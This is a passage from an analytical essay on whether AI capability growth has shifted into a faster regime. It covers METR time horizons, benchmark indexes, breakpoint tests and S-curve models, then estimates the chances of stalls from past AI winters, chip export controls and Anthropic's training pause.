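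The ratio of the two slopes was 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. The shortfall matters little because the threshold is a rule of thumb, not a significance test. The false alarm rate matters more. The method detected a real doubling of pace within two to three months in artificial data with moderate noise, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data with no change. If a forecaster initially gave an acceleration a 20% chance, an alarm would raise that only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend combining the method with other evidence. They tested it only on accelerations, so how quickly it would detect a stall is unknown.

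METR's time horizon supports the same break. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months from 2024, so growth became about 1.75 times as fast. Later models have stayed on the faster trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to their data. They had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, and two of them lowered their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months.

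In November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

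Part of the 2024 acceleration in time horizon may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks without assuming that their difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the British government's figures, the frontier was at about 4 minutes in March 2024, so it crossed most of this easier range just when growth appeared to speed up.

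But this cannot explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the British figure for February 2026 is 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the task suite changed between these measurements, but it implies about two doublings in six months, in a range where Fithian finds that difficulty is close to linear.

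Other errors in the horizons mostly affect their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings), but this should matter little to a switching model, which uses growth rather than levels. The check does not rule out an error in the doubling time itself, which could arise if METR's harder tasks had more skilled human testers.

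### Jump, bend or break

A change of slope is only one way to describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with a break, and several curves that bend steadily upwards. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. The procedure tests how well a curve forecasts, whereas a close fit to past data may only show that the curve is flexible.

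Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the trends in the ECI, time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast individual series almost as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden switch.

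Epoch AI's two lines also differ from the regimes of a switching model. Epoch AI sorted the AI models by type rather than date, so a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same month can lie on different lines. In a switching model, all AI models from the same month fall under the same regime.

The fourth series, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Most tasks in the three series that accelerated are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the faster regime may apply only to that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

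### A possible stall after GPT-4

The year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 is the best candidate for a stall. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a year later, scores 1.67. That gain of 0.07 is a fifth of the average yearly gain before the break. If that year was a stall, the fast growth after April 2024 could be a recovery regime.

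Fast growth continued after the series had caught up, when a recovery should have ended. A line that starts from GPT-4's score and rises by 0.352 a year reaches 2.34 in April 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that month, scores 2.51, which is already above the line, and the models of the following year stayed on the fast trend.

GPT-4 may also have been unusually far above the trend, in which case the next year would look slow even if underlying progress was steady. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's measure to WeirdML, has a clear example. The longest horizon rose from 1.9 hours in June 2024 to 6.2 hours with OpenAI's o1-preview in September, a gain of 1.7 doublings in three months. The next record, 8.4 hours, came seven months later and added only 0.4 doublings. Quarterly figures would show a jump followed by a long stall. Over the ten months, though, the horizon doubled 2.1 times,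 in line with the series' average doubling time of 4.8 months. The 95% range for o1-preview runs from 4.2 to 10.5 hours, so measurement error alone could have produced both the jump and the stall.

### Searching for a break in research skill

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made the most formal search for a break in an AI series. *TasteVal*, their paper, measures experimental taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. On each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test proposes experiments, and a second AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts is the baseline.

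The benchmark gives two results for every model. The compute multiplier compares speed, so a model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of two. The performance multiplier compares the final scores, regardless of how long it took to reach them.

To look for a change of trend, Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow scan. The economist Gregory Chow's original test is for a date fixed in advance. It compares S₁, the sum of squared errors around a single line through all n points, with S₂, the sum around two separate lines, one on each side of the date:

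F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)].

The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds, an intercept and a slope, and the 4 is the total for both lines. A large F means the second line removes much more error than two extra parameters normally would. The scan computes F for every release date that leaves at least three models on each side, and the date with the largest F is the estimated break.

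The fit uses 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. A single line leaves 18% of the variance in the compute multiplier unexplained, and the best pair of lines leaves 4%. These rounded values give an F-statistic of (0.14/2)/(0.04/13), or about 23. The paper's value, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 26.5. The break between the two lines falls on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3 months since, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 5 months.

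#### Why the search raises the bar

With 17 points and a date fixed in advance, F has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.8 by luck. But the scan tests about a dozen dates and keeps the best. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one of twelve passing by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

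Jaffe and Sherburn therefore calculated their own critical values with a bootstrap. They created 3,000 artificial series by adding errors drawn at random from the real data to a single straight line, so none contained a break. They ran the whole scan on each series, and the largest F reached 26.5 in fewer than one in a thousand.

This correction matters for the performance multiplier, whose largest F is 7.2, also in December 2025. For a date fixed in advance and normally distributed errors, the chance of an F that large is about 0.8%, so a researcher who ignored the search would report a clear break. In the bootstrap the chance is 12%, so Jaffe and Sherburn keep a single trend for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

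#### How much the break proves

The break in the compute multiplier is fairly robust. Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method and resampled tasks and runs, and in every variation but one, at least 91% of the resampled series contained a break. Leaving out the two newest models lowered the share to 82%. The date is less certain, since the break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of resampled series. The break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against the ECI instead of the date. The multiplier used to double every 15.7 ECI points and now doubles every 4.6, so faster general progress does not fully explain the break.

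But the two multipliers come from the same runs, and only one of them accelerated. This may be because scores typically rise quickly at first and then level off, so late in a run a slightly better researcher can reach the same score many hours sooner. Opus 5.5 ends only 14% above the experts' score but reaches their score with less than half the computing time. Steady improvement in final scores could therefore look like a sudden acceleration in speed.

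The scan also cannot distinguish a sudden break from gradual acceleration. A single line runs too low at both ends of the series and too high in the middle, as it would if the trend curved smoothly upward. The bootstrap draws its errors independently, but if the real errors tend to persist from one model to the next, series without a break will produce large values of F more often than the 3,000 artificial series did.

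### Capability as a product of S-curves

The main rival to these readings is the S-curve hypothesis, in which each method, such as larger models or reasoning training, brings fast gains at first and then runs out. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the S-curves for base and reasoning capability multiply:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + c × reasoning).

The reasoning term applies only to models with reasoning training. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the two factors add. Each factor follows an S-curve, which contributes steady growth at first and almost none at the end, so without new methods the rate of doubling eventually falls to zero. Growth accelerates only when a new factor starts, as reasoning did in September 2024.

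The paper estimates that the base curve reached its midpoint in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve's midpoint is in June 2026. An S-curve at its midpoint has reached half its ceiling, so it can double at most once more. The model therefore allows less than two further doublings of time horizon in total after June 2026. At METR's trend since 2023, two doublings take under nine months. The two models' forecasts diverge from about July 2026.

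The paper also fits a single S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025. The curve's ceiling is twice its value at that date. GPT-5, two months later, had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can be little more than four and a half hours. The paper appeared on 9 February 2026. By the end of that month the frontier was about 12 hours, and no change of task suite could close a gap that large. The single curve had fitted the earlier data very closely, but the paper measured fit by squared error in minutes. By that measure, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts 64 times as much as a 100% error on a two-minute horizon, so a few recent models largely determined the result.

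The two-curve forecast has been testable for only five months, but the evidence so far is against it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's evaluations up to November 2026 and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. TasteVal's steep trend continues through Opus 5.5. If METR had kept its earlier task suite, which was reliable only up to 16 hours, the time-horizon series might have levelled off in mid-2026, when the S-curve model predicted a plateau.

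This failure does not rule out the broader hypothesis, because its supporters can say that another method has arrived, a possibility the paper allows for. In this form the hypothesis resembles a switching model in which a stall begins when one method stops producing gains and ends when the next appears. Forecasting with it requires knowing how often new methods arrive. The data contain only one such change of method, and there was no stall to measure because reasoning models came out two months before the estimated midpoint of the base curve.

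### METR's estimate of the current pace

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal benchmark results, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

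The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
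| Anthropic's index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The choice of method can almost remove the acceleration, so it matters more here than sampling error. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

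The baseline period is the fast one that followed the 2024 break, so if both estimates are right, Anthropic's pace is now about 3.7 times (1.95 × 1.9) the pace of the whole frontier before April 2024. This figure is rough because it combines two versions of the index and compares one company with the industry.

As with the reasoning models, the change could be a one-time jump instead of a new rate. In spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might account for it. A year at 1.9 times the old pace adds 0.9 years of extra progress, and a single jump of that size would bring the series to the same level. Telling the two apart requires models from both before and after the jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards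 Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out and show a faster slope. This is the best evidence for a new regime, though it comes from one company and outsiders cannot check most of it.

METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have converted the 80% estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and shortened their forecasts accordingly.

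How long the fast regime should last depends on its cause. Fast progress driven by a burst of spending on chips ends when the money runs out. AI that speeds up AI research remains available after it is built, so the chance of leaving the regime should be lower, unless something interrupts the research itself. Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar distinction. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires both a doubling of the earlier pace and a plausible link to automated research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

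### Gaps in the record

A series of frontier models includes only models that set a new record, so its scores can never fall. A stall appears as a gap in time between two points, and a trend line fitted to the points gives that gap no special weight.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* lists the 15 record-setting models in METR's data from February 2019 to November 2025. Five date from 2023 or earlier, and the other ten fall within 18 months. Only 12 of the 28 quarters contain a new record. There is none between May 2020 and March 2022, so the data would not show a year-long halt in that period if a year of fast growth followed it. In a quarter without a record, the filter can predict the regime without updating it, but the next record then shows only the total growth since the last one.

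A quarterly model requires the forecaster to fill these gaps. Carrying the last record forward makes every wait between releases look like a short stall, while drawing a straight line between records removes real stalls along with the false ones. Epoch AI tried both methods and reached the same broad conclusion about acceleration, but a search for stalls would be much more sensitive to the choice of method.

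Release dates create similar problems. If a company finishes a model and holds it back for six months, the public series shows a stall and then a recovery, even though research never slowed. METR also does not test every model. A 2026 version of its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon.

Changes in the tests can produce what looks like a disruption followed by a recovery. Scores flatten as models approach the top of a benchmark, then jump when researchers add harder tasks and the best models pull ahead again. Even before scores near the top, a few tasks can determine the result. *How to game the METR plot* objects that important time horizon estimates rested on only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated time horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks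 that take two to four hours.

Adding longer tasks reduces the ceiling effect, but it is unclear which tasks to add. METR (2026) warned in a January note that its task distribution is not well defined, so reasonable extensions to tasks lasting months could produce quite different trends. For example, most work of that length requires collaboration, but METR's tasks do not. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that when indexes combine benchmarks in the standard way, new data change the scores of every earlier model. The dates and sizes of past regimes can therefore shift with each update.

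### Why the chance of recovery cannot be estimated

| Series | Earlier pace | Later pace | Date of change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| METR time horizon | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | 2024 | 1.75 |
| Experimental taste, compute multiplier | Doubling in 14 months | Doubling in 3 months | December 2025 | 4.7 |
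| Experimental taste, performance multiplier | Doubling in 14.6 months | No significant change | None | 1 |
| WeirdML time horizon | Doubling in 4.8 months | No sign of acceleration | None | 1 |
| Anthropic's capability index | Pace up to October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace | October 2025 | 1.9 |

No ratio in the last column is below one. A return to seven-month doublings would be the first time any of these series went back to an earlier rate. Whether that counted as a disruption or a return to normal would depend on which period the forecaster had taken as the norm.

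A program that fits two regimes to METR's series would still produce estimates, but they would be easy to misread. It would probably label the years up to early 2024 as the slow regime and the years since as the fast one. The slow regime would then have lasted about 20 quarters and ended once, which gives a 5% chance of leaving it each quarter. That figure reflects how long ordinary progress lasted before reasoning models arrived, so it can't be used to estimate how long a chip shortage or an investment collapse would last. The estimated chance of leaving the fast regime would be zero, because nobody has yet seen it end.

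If no quarter of the AI record counts as disrupted, the disrupted row of the transition matrix contains only the 33 imaginary moves from the prior, even with all the data included. Treating the year after GPT-4 as a disruption would add a single episode of about four quarters. It is doubtful that this disruption happened, and its recovery was not followed by a return to the old rate. The expected length of a disruption, and the chance that catch-up growth follows it, therefore have to come from evidence outside these series.

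## What past interruptions and expert estimates show

Older history and expert judgement offer some evidence on how often disruptions begin and end. The table lists seven interruptions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, provided most American funding for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. The H100 and H20 are Nvidia AI chips.

| Interruption | Start | End | What slowed | Catch-up afterwards |
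|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI winter | About 1974 | About 1980 | British funding and some DARPA funding | Funding boom from 1983, set off by Japanese competition |
| DARPA's speech recognition programme | 1976 | 1984 | Funding from DARPA | Funding returned, effect on progress unknown |
| Second AI winter | About 1987 | 1993 or about 2010 | Funding growth, AI start-ups, specialised computers | Deep learning in the 2010s, with no earlier trend to compare |
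| H100 shortage | 2023 | Early 2024 | Deliveries relative to orders | None needed, since sales kept growing |
| H20 licence rule | April 2025 | July 2025 on paper | Sales of one chip to China | None by the end of July 2025 |
| Nvidia's halt in South-East Asia | November 2026 | Still open | Server shipments to four countries | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Pretraining of one company's next model | Too early to tell |

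Nobody measured capability on the same scale before and after the older interruptions, and the newer ones are small or unfinished. The record can therefore help forecasters estimate how often disruptions begin and how long they last, but it contains almost no information about the chance of catch-up growth.

### The first AI winter

Most histories date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical survey of the field, and the British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. The evidence of a winter in the United States is much weaker. DARPA moved money out of robotics and asked for more reports and tangible results, but its funding of the three leading AI centres, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, hardly diminished, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

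The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst, it had 3,500. Membership therefore doubled about every 3.3 years during the supposed winter, faster than the doubling time of about four years before the winter.

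Membership measures interest, and people can join a field while its funding shrinks. Still, Haigh plausibly explains the conflicting accounts by suggesting that any American cuts hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and that researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Garvey (2018) likewise warns in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI insiders and developers wrote most accounts of the field's history.

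Speech recognition shows that research can continue after its main funder withdraws. DARPA committed $3 million a year from 1971, then ended the programme after five years amid a dispute over whether it had met its goals. It did not resume large-scale funding until 1984, eight years later. In the meantime, work continued at IBM, where two researchers hired from the programme built a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. By 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, was selling a dictation program for personal computers with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Steady funding might have produced such a program sooner.

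### The expert-systems bust

The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Annual investment reached about $1 billion in 1985 (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). The computer maker DEC reported that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The programs were also unreliable on cases their rules did not cover. Several firms had designed expensive computers for Lisp, the main AI programming language, but ordinary workstations overtook these machines and their industry collapsed.

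Figures from the National Research Council show federal funding for AI research levelling off.

| Year | Federal AI funding ($ million) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | |
| 1985 | 157 | 49% |
| 1986 | 252 | 60% |
| 1987 | 257 | 2% |
| 1988 | 274 | 7% |

Funding grew by 0.63 doublings a year up to 1986 and by 0.06 a year over the next two years. This looks like a change of regime, although funding did not fall in these years. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project to build a self-driving military vehicle. DARPA's information sciences budget, which covered basic AI research along with other computing, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The decline continued past 1993, the year usually given as the end of the AI winter.

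The end date of the second AI winter is the least certain part of this record. Depending on the measure and the country, the winter lasted six years or more than twenty, or did not happen. Haigh describes a slump of two decades, which ended only when neural networks revived in the 2010s. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in a large collection of English texts had fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency. No AI work won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Other measures kept rising. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent office changed its rules on algorithms. In South Korea, AI funding and publications grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

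Catch-up is just as hard to establish. Researchers kept working on neural networks through the slump under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so useful ideas accumulated, as a recovery regime requires. But deep learning also needed internet-scale data and fast graphics chips, which had not been building up unused during the winter. Without a capability trend from before 1987, nobody can tell whether progress in the 2010s was recovery from the slump or the start of a faster regime.

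### Chip shortages and export controls

Chip supply has become a possible cause of disruption because training now needs so much computing power. Analysts at the bank UBS put the wait for Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training AI, at eight to eleven months in late 2023 and three to four months by February 2024. Yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the three months to April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the three months to January 2024. Waits were long because orders were growing even faster than deliveries. Shipments are a better outside variable for the chance of disruption than waiting times, which would have led a forecaster to raise that chance in the middle of a boom.

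Export controls have caused sharper interruptions, but only for some buyers. In April 2025 the US government began to require an export licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant licences, but the company sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended that month. Its total data-centre revenue still rose that quarter, from $39.1 billion to $41.1 billion.

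The long-run effect of chip controls on Chinese AI also looks moderate. The United States introduced its first broad ones in October 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers were level with American ones in October 2022 and are now 12 months behind, they have covered 37 months of American progress in 49 months, about three quarters of the American pace. They were probably already behind in 2022, which would make the slowdown even smaller.

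This is a weak test of what a complete cut-off would do, because the controls leaked. Bloomberg found that at least two Chinese data centres had installed advanced Nvidia chips not approved for export to China (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The data centres had links to Megaspeed, a computing rental company that the US government has since blacklisted.

The US government has since tried to close such routes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A week earlier, new US rules had begun requiring licences to ship advanced chips to several countries in the region. Nvidia did not immediately comment, and it was unclear whether the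 halt would be temporary.

The rules give cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026). The halt could end within a quarter or two if paperwork is the only obstacle, or last for years if the government refuses the licences. An estimate of how long such interruptions last should include this one as ongoing, because leaving out unfinished interruptions would bias the estimate downwards.

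The global series depends more on the number of chips than on where they go. As long as other customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell them the servers it would have sent to Malaysia, so installed compute keeps growing elsewhere. If a blockade or an earthquake stopped the factories, there would be no servers to redirect.

### A pause by one company

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is the clearest recent case of a company choosing to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement of 30 November. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted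 the decision.

A series of frontier models follows whichever company is ahead, so one company's pause can delay it by at most the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same pace. A six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks. If Anthropic is only one month ahead, the rival catches up after a month, so the delay is one month. If Anthropic is not in the lead, its pause causes no delay. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

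Even the full six weeks would be hard to see in the data. At three doublings a year, six weeks of progress is 0.35 doublings, so losing it all in one quarter would cut that quarter's growth from 0.75 doublings to 0.40. After a long normal run, the filter in the earlier example would raise the probability of disruption only from 1.1% to 1.5%.

The real loss may be smaller. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to one model, and a company can keep improving its existing models while the next one is delayed.

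A pause could put the whole field in a disrupted regime if other leading companies joined it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes something close to this, but he distinguishes pacing, which gives companies time to make models safe, from halting training or technical progress. To pace the whole field, companies would have to agree on limits, with government support where competition between them makes agreement legally difficult. Governments would then have to agree with one another.

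He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. At the normal rate in the worked examples, a delay of one to two years is equivalent to three to six doublings, which is about half to nine tenths of the 6.7 doublings lost in an average disruption. An effective agreement would therefore count as a disrupted regime with slow but positive growth. Its length would depend on a political decision or an agreed test, so a constant chance of ending each quarter would describe it poorly.

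### Published probabilities

Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, gave the best-known early warning of an AI winter in 1984. He asked the main American AI conference to imagine that within five years DARPA's big computing programme had collapsed, every start-up had failed and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid the term AI. He called this a worst case and unlikely, but Haigh recounts that by the end of the decade it was happening much as McDermott had described. Because McDermott gave no number, a forecaster cannot derive a transition probability from his warning.

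Two forecasts from 2023 do give probabilities. One, from March, gave a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. Its author admitted that the figure was only as robust as a blog post. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Five of the conditions each rule out a different cause of derailment, and the implied chances of derailment are 30% from regulation, 10% from delays that AI itself causes, 30% from war, 10% from pandemics and 5% from severe depressions.

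To convert a probability P over n quarters into a constant quarterly entry probability q, the forecaster solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 1 − P, which gives

q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

From April 2023 to the end of 2029 there are 27 quarters, so the investment forecast gives q = 1 − 0.95^(1/27), or 0.19% per quarter. If "by 2030" includes 2030 itself, q is 0.17%. The table uses 80 quarters for the forecasts to 2043 and combines causes by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one.

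| Event, as defined in 2023 | Probability over the period | Quarterly entry probability |
|---|---|---|
| Annual AI investment falls by at least half, by 2030 | 5% | 0.19% |
| War derails progress, by 2043 | 30% | 0.44% |
| Pandemic derails progress, by 2043 | 10% | 0.13% |
| Severe depression derails progress, by 2043 | 5% | 0.06% |
| Any of these three derails progress | 40% | 0.64% |
| Any of the three, regulation or AI-caused delay | 62% | 1.2% |

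The last row is close to the 1% in the worked examples, and the first is about a fifth of that. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Progress can slow for reasons other than a fall in investment, and a fall of one half is a high threshold. The classic AI winters might not meet it on the American figures, since DARPA's support for the main laboratories barely fell in the 1970s and its information sciences budget fell by only 37% between 1991 and 1996.

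The derailment figures have the opposite problem for a quarterly model. They count only events that keep the goal out of reach until 2043, so the true chance of entering a disruption of any length should be higher than the converted figure. For example, a war that stopped progress from 2028 to 2030 would be a serious disruption for a forecast to 2031, but it might not count because there could still be enough time to reach the goal by 2043. The estimates are also conditional on the algorithms, robots and chip factories having already succeeded, and a world where that has happened may be richer or more dangerous than the average future.

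Both forecasts are more than three years old and predate the faster progress since 2024, the new export rules and Anthropic's pause. More recent work describes possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Senator, for example, describes three ways the present boom could end: disillusionment (as with expert systems), a gradual return to realistic expectations, or an "explosion" (in which the technology transforms the world as promised). He thinks a middle path is far more likely than either extreme.

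### From two winters to an entry probability

Updating the 0.19% with the historical winters would count the same evidence twice, because the forecaster who gave the 5% figure had already discussed both winters in reaching it. It is cleaner to start from the priors of the two forecasters in the section on estimation. One prior was equivalent to seeing one disruption in 100 imaginary normal quarters, and the other to seeing five.

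AI research has existed for about 70 years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the conventional dates, 12 of those years were AI winters. That leaves 58 years, or 232 quarters, in which a winter could have begun, and two did. Adding these counts to the first forecaster's imaginary ones gives an entry probability of (1 + 2)/(100 + 232), or 0.90% a quarter. The same calculation for the second forecaster gives 7/332, or 2.1%.

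These averages leave out most of the uncertainty. The first forecaster's 95% range runs from 0.19% to 2.2%, a factor of twelve, which corresponds to a 4% to 36% chance of a winter beginning in the next five years. The second forecaster's range is 0.85% to 3.9%. Seventy years of history have brought the two forecasters' estimates closer together, but either could still be wrong by a large factor.

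The result also depends on what counts as a winter. The table gives the average entry probability for each forecaster and, in brackets, the chance that a winter begins within five years, allowing for uncertainty about the rate.

| Reading of the record | Normal quarters | Winters | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters in 1974–80 and 1987–93 | 232 | 2 | 0.90% (16%) | 2.1% (34%) |
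| One winter, 1987–2010 | 188 | 1 | 0.69% (13%) | 2.1% (33%) |
| Deep learning only, since 2012 | 56 | 0 | 0.64% (11%) | 3.2% (46%) |

Haigh's objection to the first winter barely changes the rate. Removing that winter takes away an event, but his longer second winter also takes away normal quarters. The prior affects the result more than the reading of history does in every row, especially the last, which has the least data.

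The estimated length of a disruption depends heavily on which of the disputed dates are used. The earlier prior for the disrupted row had 33 imaginary quarters with three exits. Two winters of six years each add 48 quarters and two exits, so the chance of leaving becomes 5/81, or 6.2% a quarter, and the average disruption lasts 16 quarters. A single winter from 1987 to 2010 instead adds 92 quarters and one exit, so the chance is 4/125, or 3.2% a quarter, and the average disruption lasts 31 quarters, nearly eight years. Both averages are well above the 11 quarters in the worked examples. However, they describe slumps in funding and interest, and capability may recover sooner or never slow at all, as the speech recognition case suggests.

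### Whether the old winters belong in the sample

According to Haigh, early AI was so vulnerable to its funders' decisions because a few laboratories did most of the work, they depended on large and expensive computers, and their research had no clear commercial use. The first two conditions still hold for frontier AI, but it now has clear commercial uses. Senator cites figures showing that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function and that corporate investment exceeded $252 billion in 2024. If investment fell by half, it would still be more than a hundred times the 1985 figure, before adjusting for inflation.

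Other parts of the old pattern could recur. Expert systems failed commercially because many customers could not profit from them, and Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. That finding predates the much stronger models of 2026. Today's developers depend on investors rather than a military agency, and investors can withdraw from all of them at once. AI Forecast Ledger records that Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price within days of its stock market debut in November 2026. The next AI winter might begin with a fall like this, though one falling share price is far from a winter.

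A collapse in funding would probably also do more damage now than in the 1980s, when researchers could keep working on neural networks with a modest computer, and some did. Frontier training now requires very large investments in chips, so capability would follow funding more closely. Today's industry may therefore enter winters less often but lose more progress in each.

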